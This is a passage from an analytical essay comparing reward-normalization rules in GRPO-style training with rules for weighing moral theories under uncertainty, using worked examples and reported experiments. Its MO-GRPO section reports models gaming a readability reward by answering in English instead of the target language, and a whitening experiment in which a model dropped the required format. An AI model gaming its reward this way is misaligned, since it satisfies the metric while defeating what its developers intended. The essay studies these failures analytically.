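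These cases are strong evidence that not all theories have equal spread, but assuming equal spread could still be a fallback when theories can't be compared by content. Tarsney notes that Clara might think pleasure matters objectively if the pleasure-only theory is true, but matters only because people value it if the other theory is true. She would then have no reason to assume that pleasure is worth the same on both. Other pairs of theories have more than one possible point of agreement. Prioritarianism, for example, gives gains to the badly off more weight than gains to the well off. We could say that it agrees with utilitarianism about the well off and gives the badly off extra weight, or that it agrees about the badly off and discounts the well off. *Moral Uncertainty* therefore recommends equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared, and true comparisons for the rest.

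### Is a rater a voter or a thermometer?

According to Halpern and colleagues, standard reward modelling treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth. This assumption fits some ratings much better than others.

Suppose two raters check whether an answer gives the right drug dose. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. When they disagree, the first is therefore right about 13 times as often as the second. Giving them an equal say here is a mistake that could harm patients. These raters are used as measuring instruments, so the developer should correct their scales and give more weight to the more accurate one.

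Now suppose the same two people are patients judging how bluntly a model should deliver bad news. If one wants frankness and the other wants gentleness, neither has misread anything. As stakeholders, both have a claim to influence that doesn't depend on how often they agree with others, so a developer who gives the unusual rater less weight is favoring the other patient's preference rather than removing noise.

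Deciding that raters are stakeholders doesn't settle whether strong preferences should count for more. *The Sign Estimator* takes the population's average utility as its target. By that measure, siding with a mild majority against a minority that cares much more can be an arbitrarily large mistake. A developer who thinks each person is owed the same influence could accept this result but reject average utility as the target. A developer can't tell from the numbers alone whether the minority is more like the child who needs a mosquito net or the utility monster.

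Raters are often not the people with a stake in the result. A paid rater may apply a company's guidelines on behalf of millions of users. If 80% of the raters come from a group that makes up 40% of users, counting every rater equally gives that group twice its share of influence. To be fair to users, each rater from that group would then need to count for less than each of the other raters.

### Do prompts have claims?

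A prompt has no interests that a developer could neglect, and it doesn't measure anything. The usual training objective doesn't require equal weight for every prompt either. Halpern and colleagues write it as an average of rewards over a chosen distribution of prompts, so a prompt that appears twice as often counts twice as much. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread adds a second set of weights.

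One defence, already discussed, is that the division makes training faster or more stable. A developer who relies on this defence should be willing to drop the division if another choice of step sizes works just as well.

Weighting prompts equally gives more weight to people who write more of them, so it is also hard to defend as treating those people equally. If one person sends 90 prompts and ten others send one each, that person gets 90% of the weight, compared with about 9% if each person counted equally. The person most affected by a response may also not be the one who asked, as when a nurse asks about a patient's medication.

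People can usually compare what is at stake in different prompts, even if a reward model's scores on those prompts have no common scale. This is much easier than comparing average and total utilitarianism, because a wrong dose and a dull greeting both affect people, and almost anyone can say which is worse. The lack of a common scale for scores is therefore a weak reason for a developer to treat equal spread as a reasonable convention.

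## Should scores be normalized within each decision or across all of them?

A *narrow* rule normalizes scores separately in each decision, using only the options available in that decision. A *broad* rule uses one scale per scorer for every decision. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Lockhart's principle of equity is narrow, because in each situation it gives every moral theory's best action the same score and every theory's worst action the same score. GRPO is also narrow if we treat a prompt as a decision and the sampled responses as the options. So are GDPO and *MO-GRPO* (2025), which normalize each reward function separately within a prompt's group of responses. *QoNext* is broad, because it normalizes all of a rater's scores with the same mean and standard deviation.

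*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours broad rules, which normalize across decisions. Its preferred version divides a theory's scores by their expected range or variance over all the sets of options the person might face. It objects that narrow rules, which normalize within each decision, erase differences in stakes between decisions and recommend cyclical choices.

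### When every decision has equal stakes

Whether to tell a lie may matter little on a utilitarian view and a great deal on a Kantian one. Suppose someone with equal credence in the two theories faces two decisions.

| Decision | Kantian theory | Utilitarian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth or a convenient lie | Truth better by 100 | Lie better by 1 |
| Fund clinic X or clinic Y | Y better by 1 | X better by 100 |

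A narrow rule gives all four gaps the same size, so both decisions end in a tie. A broad rule divides each theory's scores by the square root of its average variance across the two decisions. With two options, the standard deviation is half the gap, so each theory has a variance of 2,500 in one decision and 0.25 in the other. The square root of the average is about 35 for both theories. Dividing by 35 preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, so the person tells the truth and funds clinic X. Each theory prevails in the decision that is more important according to that theory.

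The two rules differ more when credences are unequal. If the person has 51% credence in utilitarianism, a narrow rule follows utilitarianism in both decisions, and in every other choice between two options where the theories disagree. Under the broad rule, the person keeps telling the truth until credence in the Kantian theory falls to about 1%. It is therefore hard to describe a narrow rule as giving theories an equal say, because it can give them the same spread in every decision and still follow the same theory every time.

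### Three choices that form a circle

In a choice between two options, a narrow rule can take into account only which one each scorer prefers. Dividing by any of the divisors described earlier makes the gap between the two scores the same size for every scorer, so the option whose supporters have more total weight wins, as in a weighted vote.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use this fact to prove that every narrow rule can produce cycles. Their example, with the options relabelled, has three scorers:

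| | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Scorer 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If only A and B are available, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 because scorers 1 and 2 prefer it. Between B and C, B wins by the same margin because scorers 1 and 3 prefer it. Between C and A, C wins by 0.6 to 0.4 because scorers 2 and 3 prefer it. Someone who starts with B and follows the rule would pay a little to exchange B for A, pay again to exchange A for C, and pay a third time to get B back.

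A broad rule that counts the three options equally avoids this. All three scorers use the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the rule divides their scores by the same number. Before division, the weighted totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. These totals don't depend on which options are available, so A beats C even when B is absent.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call the cycles a reason to reject narrow rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. They put more weight on the fact that narrow rules lose information about how much is at stake in each decision. Someone who always had all three options would never run into the cycle, because the narrow rule would also pick A.

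### Groups of two responses

The two-option case arises in GRPO whenever it samples only two responses to a prompt. The division then preserves only which response scored higher. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, apart from the penalty for leaving the reference model, training with groups of two raises the probability that a new response beats one from the previous policy.

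An answer can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose the model can answer a dosage question cautiously, for a reward of 5, or guess. A guess has a 60% chance of being right and earning 6, but earns −50 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore has an average reward of −16.4. But it beats the cautious answer in 60% of pairs, so training with groups of two makes guessing more common. In a large group, the −50 pulls down the average advantage of guessing, and training favours caution. Larger groups therefore keep the relative sizes of reward gaps within a prompt, although they still lose differences in size between prompts.

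If the trainer normalizes several reward functions separately and adds the results, they can create a cycle among fixed responses, which a single function cannot do because its scores put the responses in one order. Suppose the three scorers in the table are reward functions and A, B and C are the only responses. With groups of two, training pushes a policy that mostly writes A towards C, then towards B, then back towards A. The expected updates cancel only if the policy writes A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* finds a related effect in larger groups. If part of a response's reward comes at the expense of the others in its group, GRPO's update can have a rotating component, and then it does not climb towards the maximum of any objective.

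### Knowing the spread over all decisions

Broad rules are harder to use than narrow ones, which require only the scores of the available options. To apply a broad rule, we must know roughly where those options lie in the distribution of all possible options, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that people often won't know this. They reply that their rule is a criterion for what it is right to do under moral uncertainty, and that which procedure people should follow is a separate question.

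A developer cannot use that reply, because the training code needs a number. But a developer can sample thousands of prompts and score responses to them, which nobody can do for all the decisions in a life. The estimate will be poor if most of what is at stake depends on rare decisions. Suppose one decision in 10,000 has a gap 1,000 times the usual size. Including such decisions raises the average variance about a hundredfold and the standard deviation about tenfold. A sample of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing them all, in which case the estimated standard deviation would be about ten times too small and the scorer would get about ten times its proper weight.

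Normalizing across decisions also requires choosing which decisions to count and how heavily. Sepielli suggested normalizing over all conceivable options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that, on many moral views, an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else the person could have done, so the option has no single score to normalize. They instead average over sets of options, which requires a probability for each set.

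The obvious candidate is the person's own current estimate of which decisions lie ahead. But that estimate changes as the person learns and acts, and the scale changes with it. For example, suppose Dana has 40% credence in a theory on which only lying matters, and every lie is equally bad. She has 60% credence in a theory on which every decision has the same stakes, and on which convenient lies are worth telling. Let f be the share of her decisions that involve such a lie. The first theory's standard deviation is half its gap multiplied by √f, so the normalized gaps, weighted by credence, are

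against lying: 0.4 × 2/√f
for lying: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

At present f is 10% and the case against lying is 2.5, so Dana should tell the truth. She is considering a job as a diplomat, where f would be 60%. The case against lying would then be only 1.03, so in that job she should lie. If she takes the job intending to stay honest, following her rule will mean abandoning that plan, even though she will have learned nothing new about whether lying is wrong.

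Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoid such reversals by using the person's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person starts from before any evidence. Because this prior never changes, the scale doesn't either. It is less clear where the prior comes from. On one view of probability, it is just a psychological fact about the person, so the right balance between Kantianism and utilitarianism would depend on an accident of psychology. When the scorers are people, their priors will differ, and somebody has to choose one for everyone. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer that combining the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities already requires a common set of probabilities, so their rule adds no new difficulty.

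### A weighting that moves at every step

Training by reinforcement learning weights options by how often the current policy produces them. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups the reward part of GRPO's objective for one prompt becomes

(average reward of new policy − average reward of old policy) / standard deviation of reward under old policy

The old policy is the one that generated the latest samples, so each round of training changes the divisor for the next. The philosophers wanted to avoid this kind of moving scale. Once the model stops producing a response, that response no longer affects the divisor, however bad it would be.

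Pooling statistics over many prompts makes a normalization rule apply more broadly but does not keep it fixed. *K-Score* (2026), which proposes a different way to track rewards, notes that running averages depend on how quickly they discard old data and become unreliable when the policy changes the distribution of rewards.

The closest thing in training to a fixed prior is a set of statistics that the developer measures once and then freezes. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) freeze such statistics for a medical model with several reward functions, because updates can oscillate if the statistics change with the policy. They still adjust the weights of the reward functions during training, but by rules they chose for that purpose, based on difficulty, risk and redundancy. They then pass the combined reward to GRPO. If GRPO keeps its usual division, the frozen statistics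 fix the scale of the reward functions relative to one another, but the scale of each prompt still drifts.

Freezing the statistics also preserves the peculiarities of the model they came from. If that model gives a forbidden answer once in a hundred attempts, a penalty of 1 for such answers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so normalization multiplies the penalty by about ten. If the model gives a forbidden answer only once in ten thousand attempts, normalization multiplies the same penalty by about a hundred.

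### Moral theories vote in a grid world

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, were the first to apply variance normalization to decisions made in sequence. Their agent moves through a series of *states* and picks an action in each one. For every moral theory i, it learns Q_i(s, a), the total future choice-worthiness to expect on that theory after taking action a in state s. The divisor for a theory is the square root of

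σ_i² = average over states s of [average over actions a of (Q_i(s, a) − mean of Q_i in s)²]

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ credence in theory i × (Q_i(s, a) − mean of Q_i in s) / σ_i

They call this *variance voting*. It is a broad rule because each theory has the same σ in every state, but the average covers only the states that the agent's current policy visits.

They compare it with *Nash voting*, in which a separately trained agent represents each theory. All the agents receive the same budget for an episode and spend it on votes for or against actions. The algorithm multiplies the votes by the credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. If it multiplied the budgets instead, dividing a theory into versions could change the result. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of the budget, and two theories have 40% and 60% of the total budget.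 They can cast votes of √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.6 = 0.77, so the second wins. If we then notice that the first theory comes in two versions, with 20% each, they can cast 2√0.2 = 0.89 between them and win, although nobody's moral views have changed.

Variance voting follows from Nash voting if votes must be honest, meaning that a theory's votes must equal (Q − β)/α and it can choose only the zero (β) and the unit (α) of its scale. Each vote again uses up its square from a budget of one unit per action in each state. Changing β adds the same amount to the votes for all actions in a state, so the β that uses the least budget is the mean of Q in that state. The smallest α that then fits the budget is σ. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of states, which is a strong assumption because the agent's choices normally determine which states it reaches.

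The test environments are small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch in time and diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts, while under deontology, a view based on duties, only those the agent harms by acting count. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each method for 10 million steps with X between 1 and 10, then recorded its choice at 300 levels of credence and 300 values of X.

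| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does a larger X make switching more likely? | No | Yes |
| Does the agent ever choose a compromise? | Almost never | Yes, if credences are similar |
| Does an option that neither theory wants change the result? | No | Yes |

The result of Nash voting did not depend on X because an agent facing its last decision has no reason to save any of its budget. Both sides spent everything, and the theory with more credence won, as it would under a narrow rule. When each episode contained two trolley problems and the agents did not know how large X would be in the second, they sometimes saved votes in the first, and the result then depended on X.

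Variance voting responds to X because it averages over episodes. In a simplified version, each episode is one choice between hitting X people and hitting one, with all values of X from 1 to 10 equally likely. Utilitarianism's divisor is then 2.6 and deontology's is 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if (X − 1)/2.6 exceeds 1/0.5, which happens when X is above 6.2. Normalizing separately for each X would produce a tie every time.

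In the second test, the agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and there were two people on the side track. Pushing, switching and doing nothing scored −1, −2 and −X on utilitarianism and −4, −1 and 0 on deontology. Switching was the natural compromise, but under Nash voting the option favoured by the theory with more credence won. When the voting agents trained without knowing which theory they would face, they sometimes chose switching. This suggests that tactical voting against a known opponent caused part of the problem.

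The third test added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory favours it, but it widens the spread of the utilitarian scores and so reduces their weight, as response F did to Alice's scores. In the simplified calculation with X at 10, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. Adding doomsday raises that threshold to 78%. Deleting options that every theory ranks as inferior would help, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the problem would return if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured doomsday.

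Another error arose when the agent had to make several decisions in sequence. In a grid where it had to lie to a guard before it could push the man, a standard learning method often made it lie and then not push. That is worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. The method had scored the lie as if utilitarianism would also control the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman eliminated the error, apart from rare instabilities, by estimating each theory's future scores from what the combined policy would actually do.

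These results come from toy environments with a single training run for each variant, and several Nash voting runs never stabilized. They illustrate how the rules behave but do not show how often the failures would occur in a larger system.

### Variances that never settle

Variance voting reached stable divisors in these grids, but Ecoffet and Lehman also construct a case where it cannot reach them. Two theories have equal credence. In the first state, going right scores 100 higher than going left under theory 1, and 100 lower under theory 2. The agent then makes a second choice, in which the same option is better under both theories. If the agent went left, that option is better by 4 under theory 1 and by 20 under theory 2. If it went right, the option is better by 20 under theory 1 and by 4 under theory 2.

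If the policy goes left, the average variances are

theory 1: (50² + 2²)/2 = 1,252
theory 2: (50² + 10²)/2 = 1,300

Theory 1 has the smaller divisor, so its vote is slightly stronger and the agent switches to the right. The variances then swap, so theory 2's vote becomes stronger and the agent switches back to the left. No policy that always makes the same choice is stable, but one that goes each way half the time would be, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm they expect would find it. A fixed weighting that counts left and right equally would also end the cycling, because both theories would have the same variance whatever the agent did.

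### Proposals since 2021

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, treat the agent's entire policy as one option, so there is only one decision, and narrow and broad rules coincide. They put each person's average reward on a scale from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best, and both ends stay fixed during training. They also adapt voting rules that rank a policy by the share of all possible policies a person likes less. They measure that share by volume in a space that describes policies by how often they take each action in each state. The measure is fixed, but it depends on how the designer divides the world into states and actions. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some of the voting rules are computationally hard, but obtain practical solutions with mixed integer linear programming. However, their description of a policy requires a number for every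 pair of state and action, and a language model has far too many pairs to list because its states are all the texts it might be continuing.

Other researchers have moved away from normalization. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot with 1% credence in a duty-based theory whose scores are thousands of times larger than those of its rival. If the robot weights each theory's scores by credence and adds them up, it follows the duty-based theory. Normalizing within each decision would prevent this, but Szabo and colleagues think the difference in size reflects the content of the theories and cannot simply be removed. They assume a common scale and replace the weighted average with a median or a trimmed mean. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses neither credences nor a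 common scale. Stakeholders rank the theories, allowing ties, and the planner searches for the actions least likely to draw justified criticism afterwards.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let a theory's weight vary even between options in the same decision. In their example, a robot can save either a patient or a supply of insulin. It can predict the result of saving the patient but not the long-run value of the insulin, so they give utilitarianism less weight when scoring the insulin option. They prove that a broad class of rules with such weights can choose an option that every theory ranks below another available option. Suppose theory 1 scores two options 3 and 2, and theory 2 scores them 9 and 8. Theory 1 has 90% of the weight for the first option and 10% for the second, and theory 2 has the rest. The weighted totals are then 3.6 and 7.4, so the second option wins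 although both theories prefer the first.

Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it is not necessarily a defect. But the robot could instead account for its uncertainty by lowering the utilitarian score of the insulin option to reflect the chance that nobody will need the insulin, without changing the weight of utilitarianism. An option that every theory still ranked lower could then never win.

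## What happens when several reward functions are normalized separately and then added?

Normalizing each reward function separately stops the one with the widest spread from controlling training. It also gives extra influence to any criterion that a developer scores twice, and it can magnify trivial differences between responses.

### Adding the rewards first

Suppose a developer adds several rewards and GRPO standardizes the total. *MO-GRPO* measures each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of reward i across a prompt's responses, σ the standard deviation of the total, and X_i the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) Reward i's covariance with the total is its own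 variance plus X_i, so

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ_i σ)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the total is σ_i/σ, where σ_i is the reward's standard deviation and σ is the total's. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward therefore almost entirely determines which responses training encourages. Dr. GRPO skips the final division by σ but has the same problem, because that division scales all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged.

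Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, have a different objection to adding first. Suppose two checks each award 0 or 1, and the model writes two responses. GRPO's last step divides by the standard deviation of the totals, so with only two responses the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. If one response fails both checks, the other therefore gets the same advantage for passing both as for passing one.

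Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for continuous rewards in *BalCapRL*, a method for training image captioners. If the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing them, a response's advantage depends only on its total reward, not on which rewards contributed to it. This is a defect only if the developer wants to maximize something other than the total.

### Standardizing each reward before adding

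MO-GRPO and GDPO standardize first and add afterwards:

advantage of a response = Σ (r_i − group mean of r_i) / σ_i

This is the narrow form of the variance rule, with reward functions as the scorers. GDPO also lets the developer weight the standardized rewards, and it then standardizes their sums over the whole batch. This step divides every sum by the same number, so it does not affect the balance between rewards.

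For K equally weighted rewards in a large group, MO-GRPO proves that

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (1 + Z_i) / √(K + Y)

where Z_i is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of all the Z_i. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its scale. With two rewards that is 0.71.

In the example with two checks, GDPO gives advantages of ±0.71 when the totals are 0 and 1, and ±1.41 when they are 0 and 2. If two of three responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, all three totals are 1. With equal weights, GDPO then gives all three responses an advantage of zero, as GRPO does, because the second reward is 1 minus the first and the standardized scores cancel. So GDPO doesn't help in this case when the weights are equal, although Liu and colleagues say it does.

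### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

MO-GRPO's simplest experiment is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with uncertain rewards. There were 50 options and three rewards, which tracked the same underlying value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Over five seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The set-up favours MO-GRPO, though, because the reward that dominates the sum is also the least informative. The true values have a standard deviation of 1, so noise makes up about 99% of the first reward's variance across options and only 1% of the third's.

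The translation experiments are more realistic. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of how close a translation is to a reference, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. On WMT24, a standard translation test set, GRPO raised the model's average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and BLEURT was 0.66.

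A similar failure occurred in Chinese with another readability measure. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% with GRPO and 70.7% with Dr. GRPO, and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's WMT24 translations with those of the same model before training. It preferred the trained model's version this often, in per cent:

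| Target language and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

There is reason to be cautious about the size of these gaps. MO-GRPO barely changed Qwen's scores in Japanese (BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability rose from 0.66 to 0.67), yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time, so the judge must have been responding to something the two rewards barely measure. Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO in four of the five rows can't come from a better balance between rewards either. A likelier explanation is that these rewards have standard deviations well below 1, so not dividing by them strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward and keeps the model closer to where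 it started.

Two further tests suggest that the scale of the rewards matters more than computing it separately for each prompt. The first used a fixed mean and standard deviation for each reward, estimated from older translation data. This also prevented the collapse into English, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. The second added a large penalty for text that was not in Chinese, which removed most of the difference between the methods. Llama's share of such text fell to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO, and the win rates were 71.5% and 74.0%.

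When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also keep the model from improving on either. In an instruction-following test, MO-GRPO combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Both scores stayed almost unchanged, which the paper describes as the right result. By the paper's formula, two rewards with correlation ρ each have a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, which falls to zero as ρ approaches −1. Whether the model should then stay unchanged depends on whether the two rewards matter equally.

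GDPO's gains in experiments were smaller. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. With GDPO, its accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. In a maths experiment with a length limit, another 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, but 91.5% of its responses then exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from GRPO to GDPO improved accuracy by about 2% on average.

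### Counting one criterion twice

Suppose a developer rewards accuracy and politeness, which are uncorrelated, and then adds a second accuracy reward identical to the first. Each accuracy reward now has a correlation of 1 with its twin and 0 with politeness. So Z is 1 for the twins and 0 for politeness, Y is 2, and MO-GRPO's formula gives

each accuracy reward: (1 + 1) / √(3 + 2) = 0.89
politeness: (1 + 0) / √(3 + 2) = 0.45

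Before the split, both figures were 0.71. The same formula covers other cases:

| Accuracy rewards | Correlation of each with the advantage | Correlation of politeness with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two, correlated at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two identical | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Five identical | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Whoever writes the list of rewards can therefore strengthen a criterion by splitting it into two rewards. Splitting a moral theory doesn't have this effect when each theory's normalized score is weighted by its credence, because the two versions have to share the original theory's credence. A developer could likewise halve the weights of the two rewards, but would first have to notice that they measure the same criterion.

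Overlapping rewards are common. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains programming models with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing all tests, each of which requires the one before. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) trains a tool-calling model whose secondary rewards are all zero unless its accuracy score is positive. The paper calculates that when each reward is standardized over the batch, correlations between rewards account for 34% of the variance of the sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

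### Stretching failures and trivial gaps

Some developers use a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, and score each response on every criterion. Suppose three responses score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on an essential criterion with a pass mark of 0.5. If the trainer rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1, the response that scored 0.3 receives a 1, even though it failed the criterion.

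*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two guards against this. If no response in the group exceeds the pass mark, the first guard limits the stretched scores to between 0 and 0.5, so the three failures score 0, 0.25 and 0.5. If no response falls below the pass mark, the scores run from 0.5 to 1. The second guard sets a response's whole reward to zero if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or below 1 on two or more.

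The guards reduce the damage but don't remove it. The best failure scores exactly 0.5, so it can pass the second guard if it has full marks on the other essential criteria. GRPO then standardizes the final rewards within the group. If every other response has a reward of zero, the best failure gets the same advantage as it would if its own reward were the maximum. Reinforcing the best of several failures can be a sensible way to start training a model, but the size of the update no longer reflects the failure.

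Standardization also magnifies differences between responses that are all good. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight responses and two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness and one for length, where a wrong answer gets no length reward. If all eight answers are correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the rest, its summed score is −2.47. In another group, where four answers are right with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87, a smaller penalty than the correct answer received for its slightly lower length score.

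Chen and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, to stabilize rewards that hardly vary. The constant has little effect unless it is comparable in size to the standard deviation. In the example of eight correct answers, the length scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0035, so the constant of 0.0001 that Olaleye and colleagues use would shrink the penalty by only 3%.

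### What a weight of 0.3 comes to mean

Olaleye and colleagues prove that GDPO's effective weight on each raw reward is the assigned weight divided by that reward's standard deviation on the prompt. A developer who gives length a weight of 0.3 and correctness a weight of 1 probably intends correctness to matter more. But if the standard deviation on some prompt is 0.05 for length and 0.5 for correctness, the effective weights are 6 for length and 2 for correctness. On another prompt, correctness may have the larger effective weight.

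Liu and colleagues found that changing the weights had little effect. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of AIME responses over the limit changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points with GDPO and 0.4 with GRPO. Responses clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was 0.25. Since GRPO showed the same pattern, separate normalization can't be the only cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness.

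Once every response satisfies a reward, that reward's standardized scores are all zero, so its weight has no effect. *JudgePanel* (2026), a method for training models to judge other models' answers, therefore adjusts the weights during training according to how far each reward is from a target. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also reweights standardized rewards as some of them saturate. It shows that stronger reweighting can reverse the sign of a response's advantage if the response does well on one reward and badly on another. In both methods, the weights depend on the model's progress as well as the developer's priorities.

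### Repairs and their price

The simplest fix is to make a secondary reward conditional on the main one. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO improved from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, but its share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. In *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026) train a model to transcribe documents, rewarding it for well-formed tables and formulas only if the text is accurate enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, recommends such conditions after four attempts at normalizing each reward separately failed to beat an earlier method. Those attempts are weak evidence, since one was unstable and another ran out of memory.

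A condition of this kind doesn't help in the example of eight correct answers, because all of them meet it. CONCUR goes further by changing the secondary reward's standardized scores as little as possible, subject to two constraints. No response may get a lower secondary score than one that did worse on the main reward, and responses with full marks on the main reward must all get the same secondary score, so length has no effect in the example.

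Leng and colleagues tested CONCUR on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction following and writing. Its default version raised three models' averages over 15 benchmarks above those with GDPO, from 54.3 to 58.7, from 58.4 to 64.0 and from 53.9 to 59.1. Dropping the secondary rewards improved the first model's maths score by 7.9 points, slightly more than CONCUR did, but lowered its writing score by 5.3. CONCUR achieves its gains by no longer giving the rewards equal influence. The smallest difference in the main reward overrides any difference in a secondary one, and Leng and colleagues concede that this is wrong for a developer who would accept a small loss in the main reward for a large gain in a secondary one.

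CorrGRPO instead keeps the raw total and changes only the divisor. In one of its examples, a single large-scale reward contributes 91% of the total's variance and so largely determines GRPO's divisor. CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. This preserves the developer's weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO averaged a 51.5% success rate on four programming benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. But it still uses the same divisor for all of a prompt's responses, so each reward has the same correlation with the advantage as under GRPO. A large-scale reward therefore still dominates unless the developer has given it a small weight.

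Olaleye and colleagues address double counting by *whitening* the standardized rewards, which means converting them into uncorrelated scores before applying the weights. For two identical accuracy rewards and one politeness reward, all with weight 1, whitening reduces the combined weight of accuracy from 2 to about 1.41. They mention another correction that would reduce it to 1 by choosing the weights so that each reward's covariance with the total equals its intended weight, but they don't pursue it.

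When two rewards have different weights, whitening can make the smaller weight negative. With weights a > b > 0, this happens once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a maths experiment with those weights, the rewards for correct answers and correct formatting had a correlation of about 0.98, which made the effective weights 2.94 and −2.01. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

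Whitening also didn't improve results on new problems. With three rewards in the tool-calling task, it raised the training reward by 3.8% over GDPO, but accuracy on held-out prompts was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference within the noise. With four rewards, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or to leave them unwhitened. To merge them, someone has to decide when two criteria are similar enough to count as one.

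## Can raters who use a scale differently be put on a common one?

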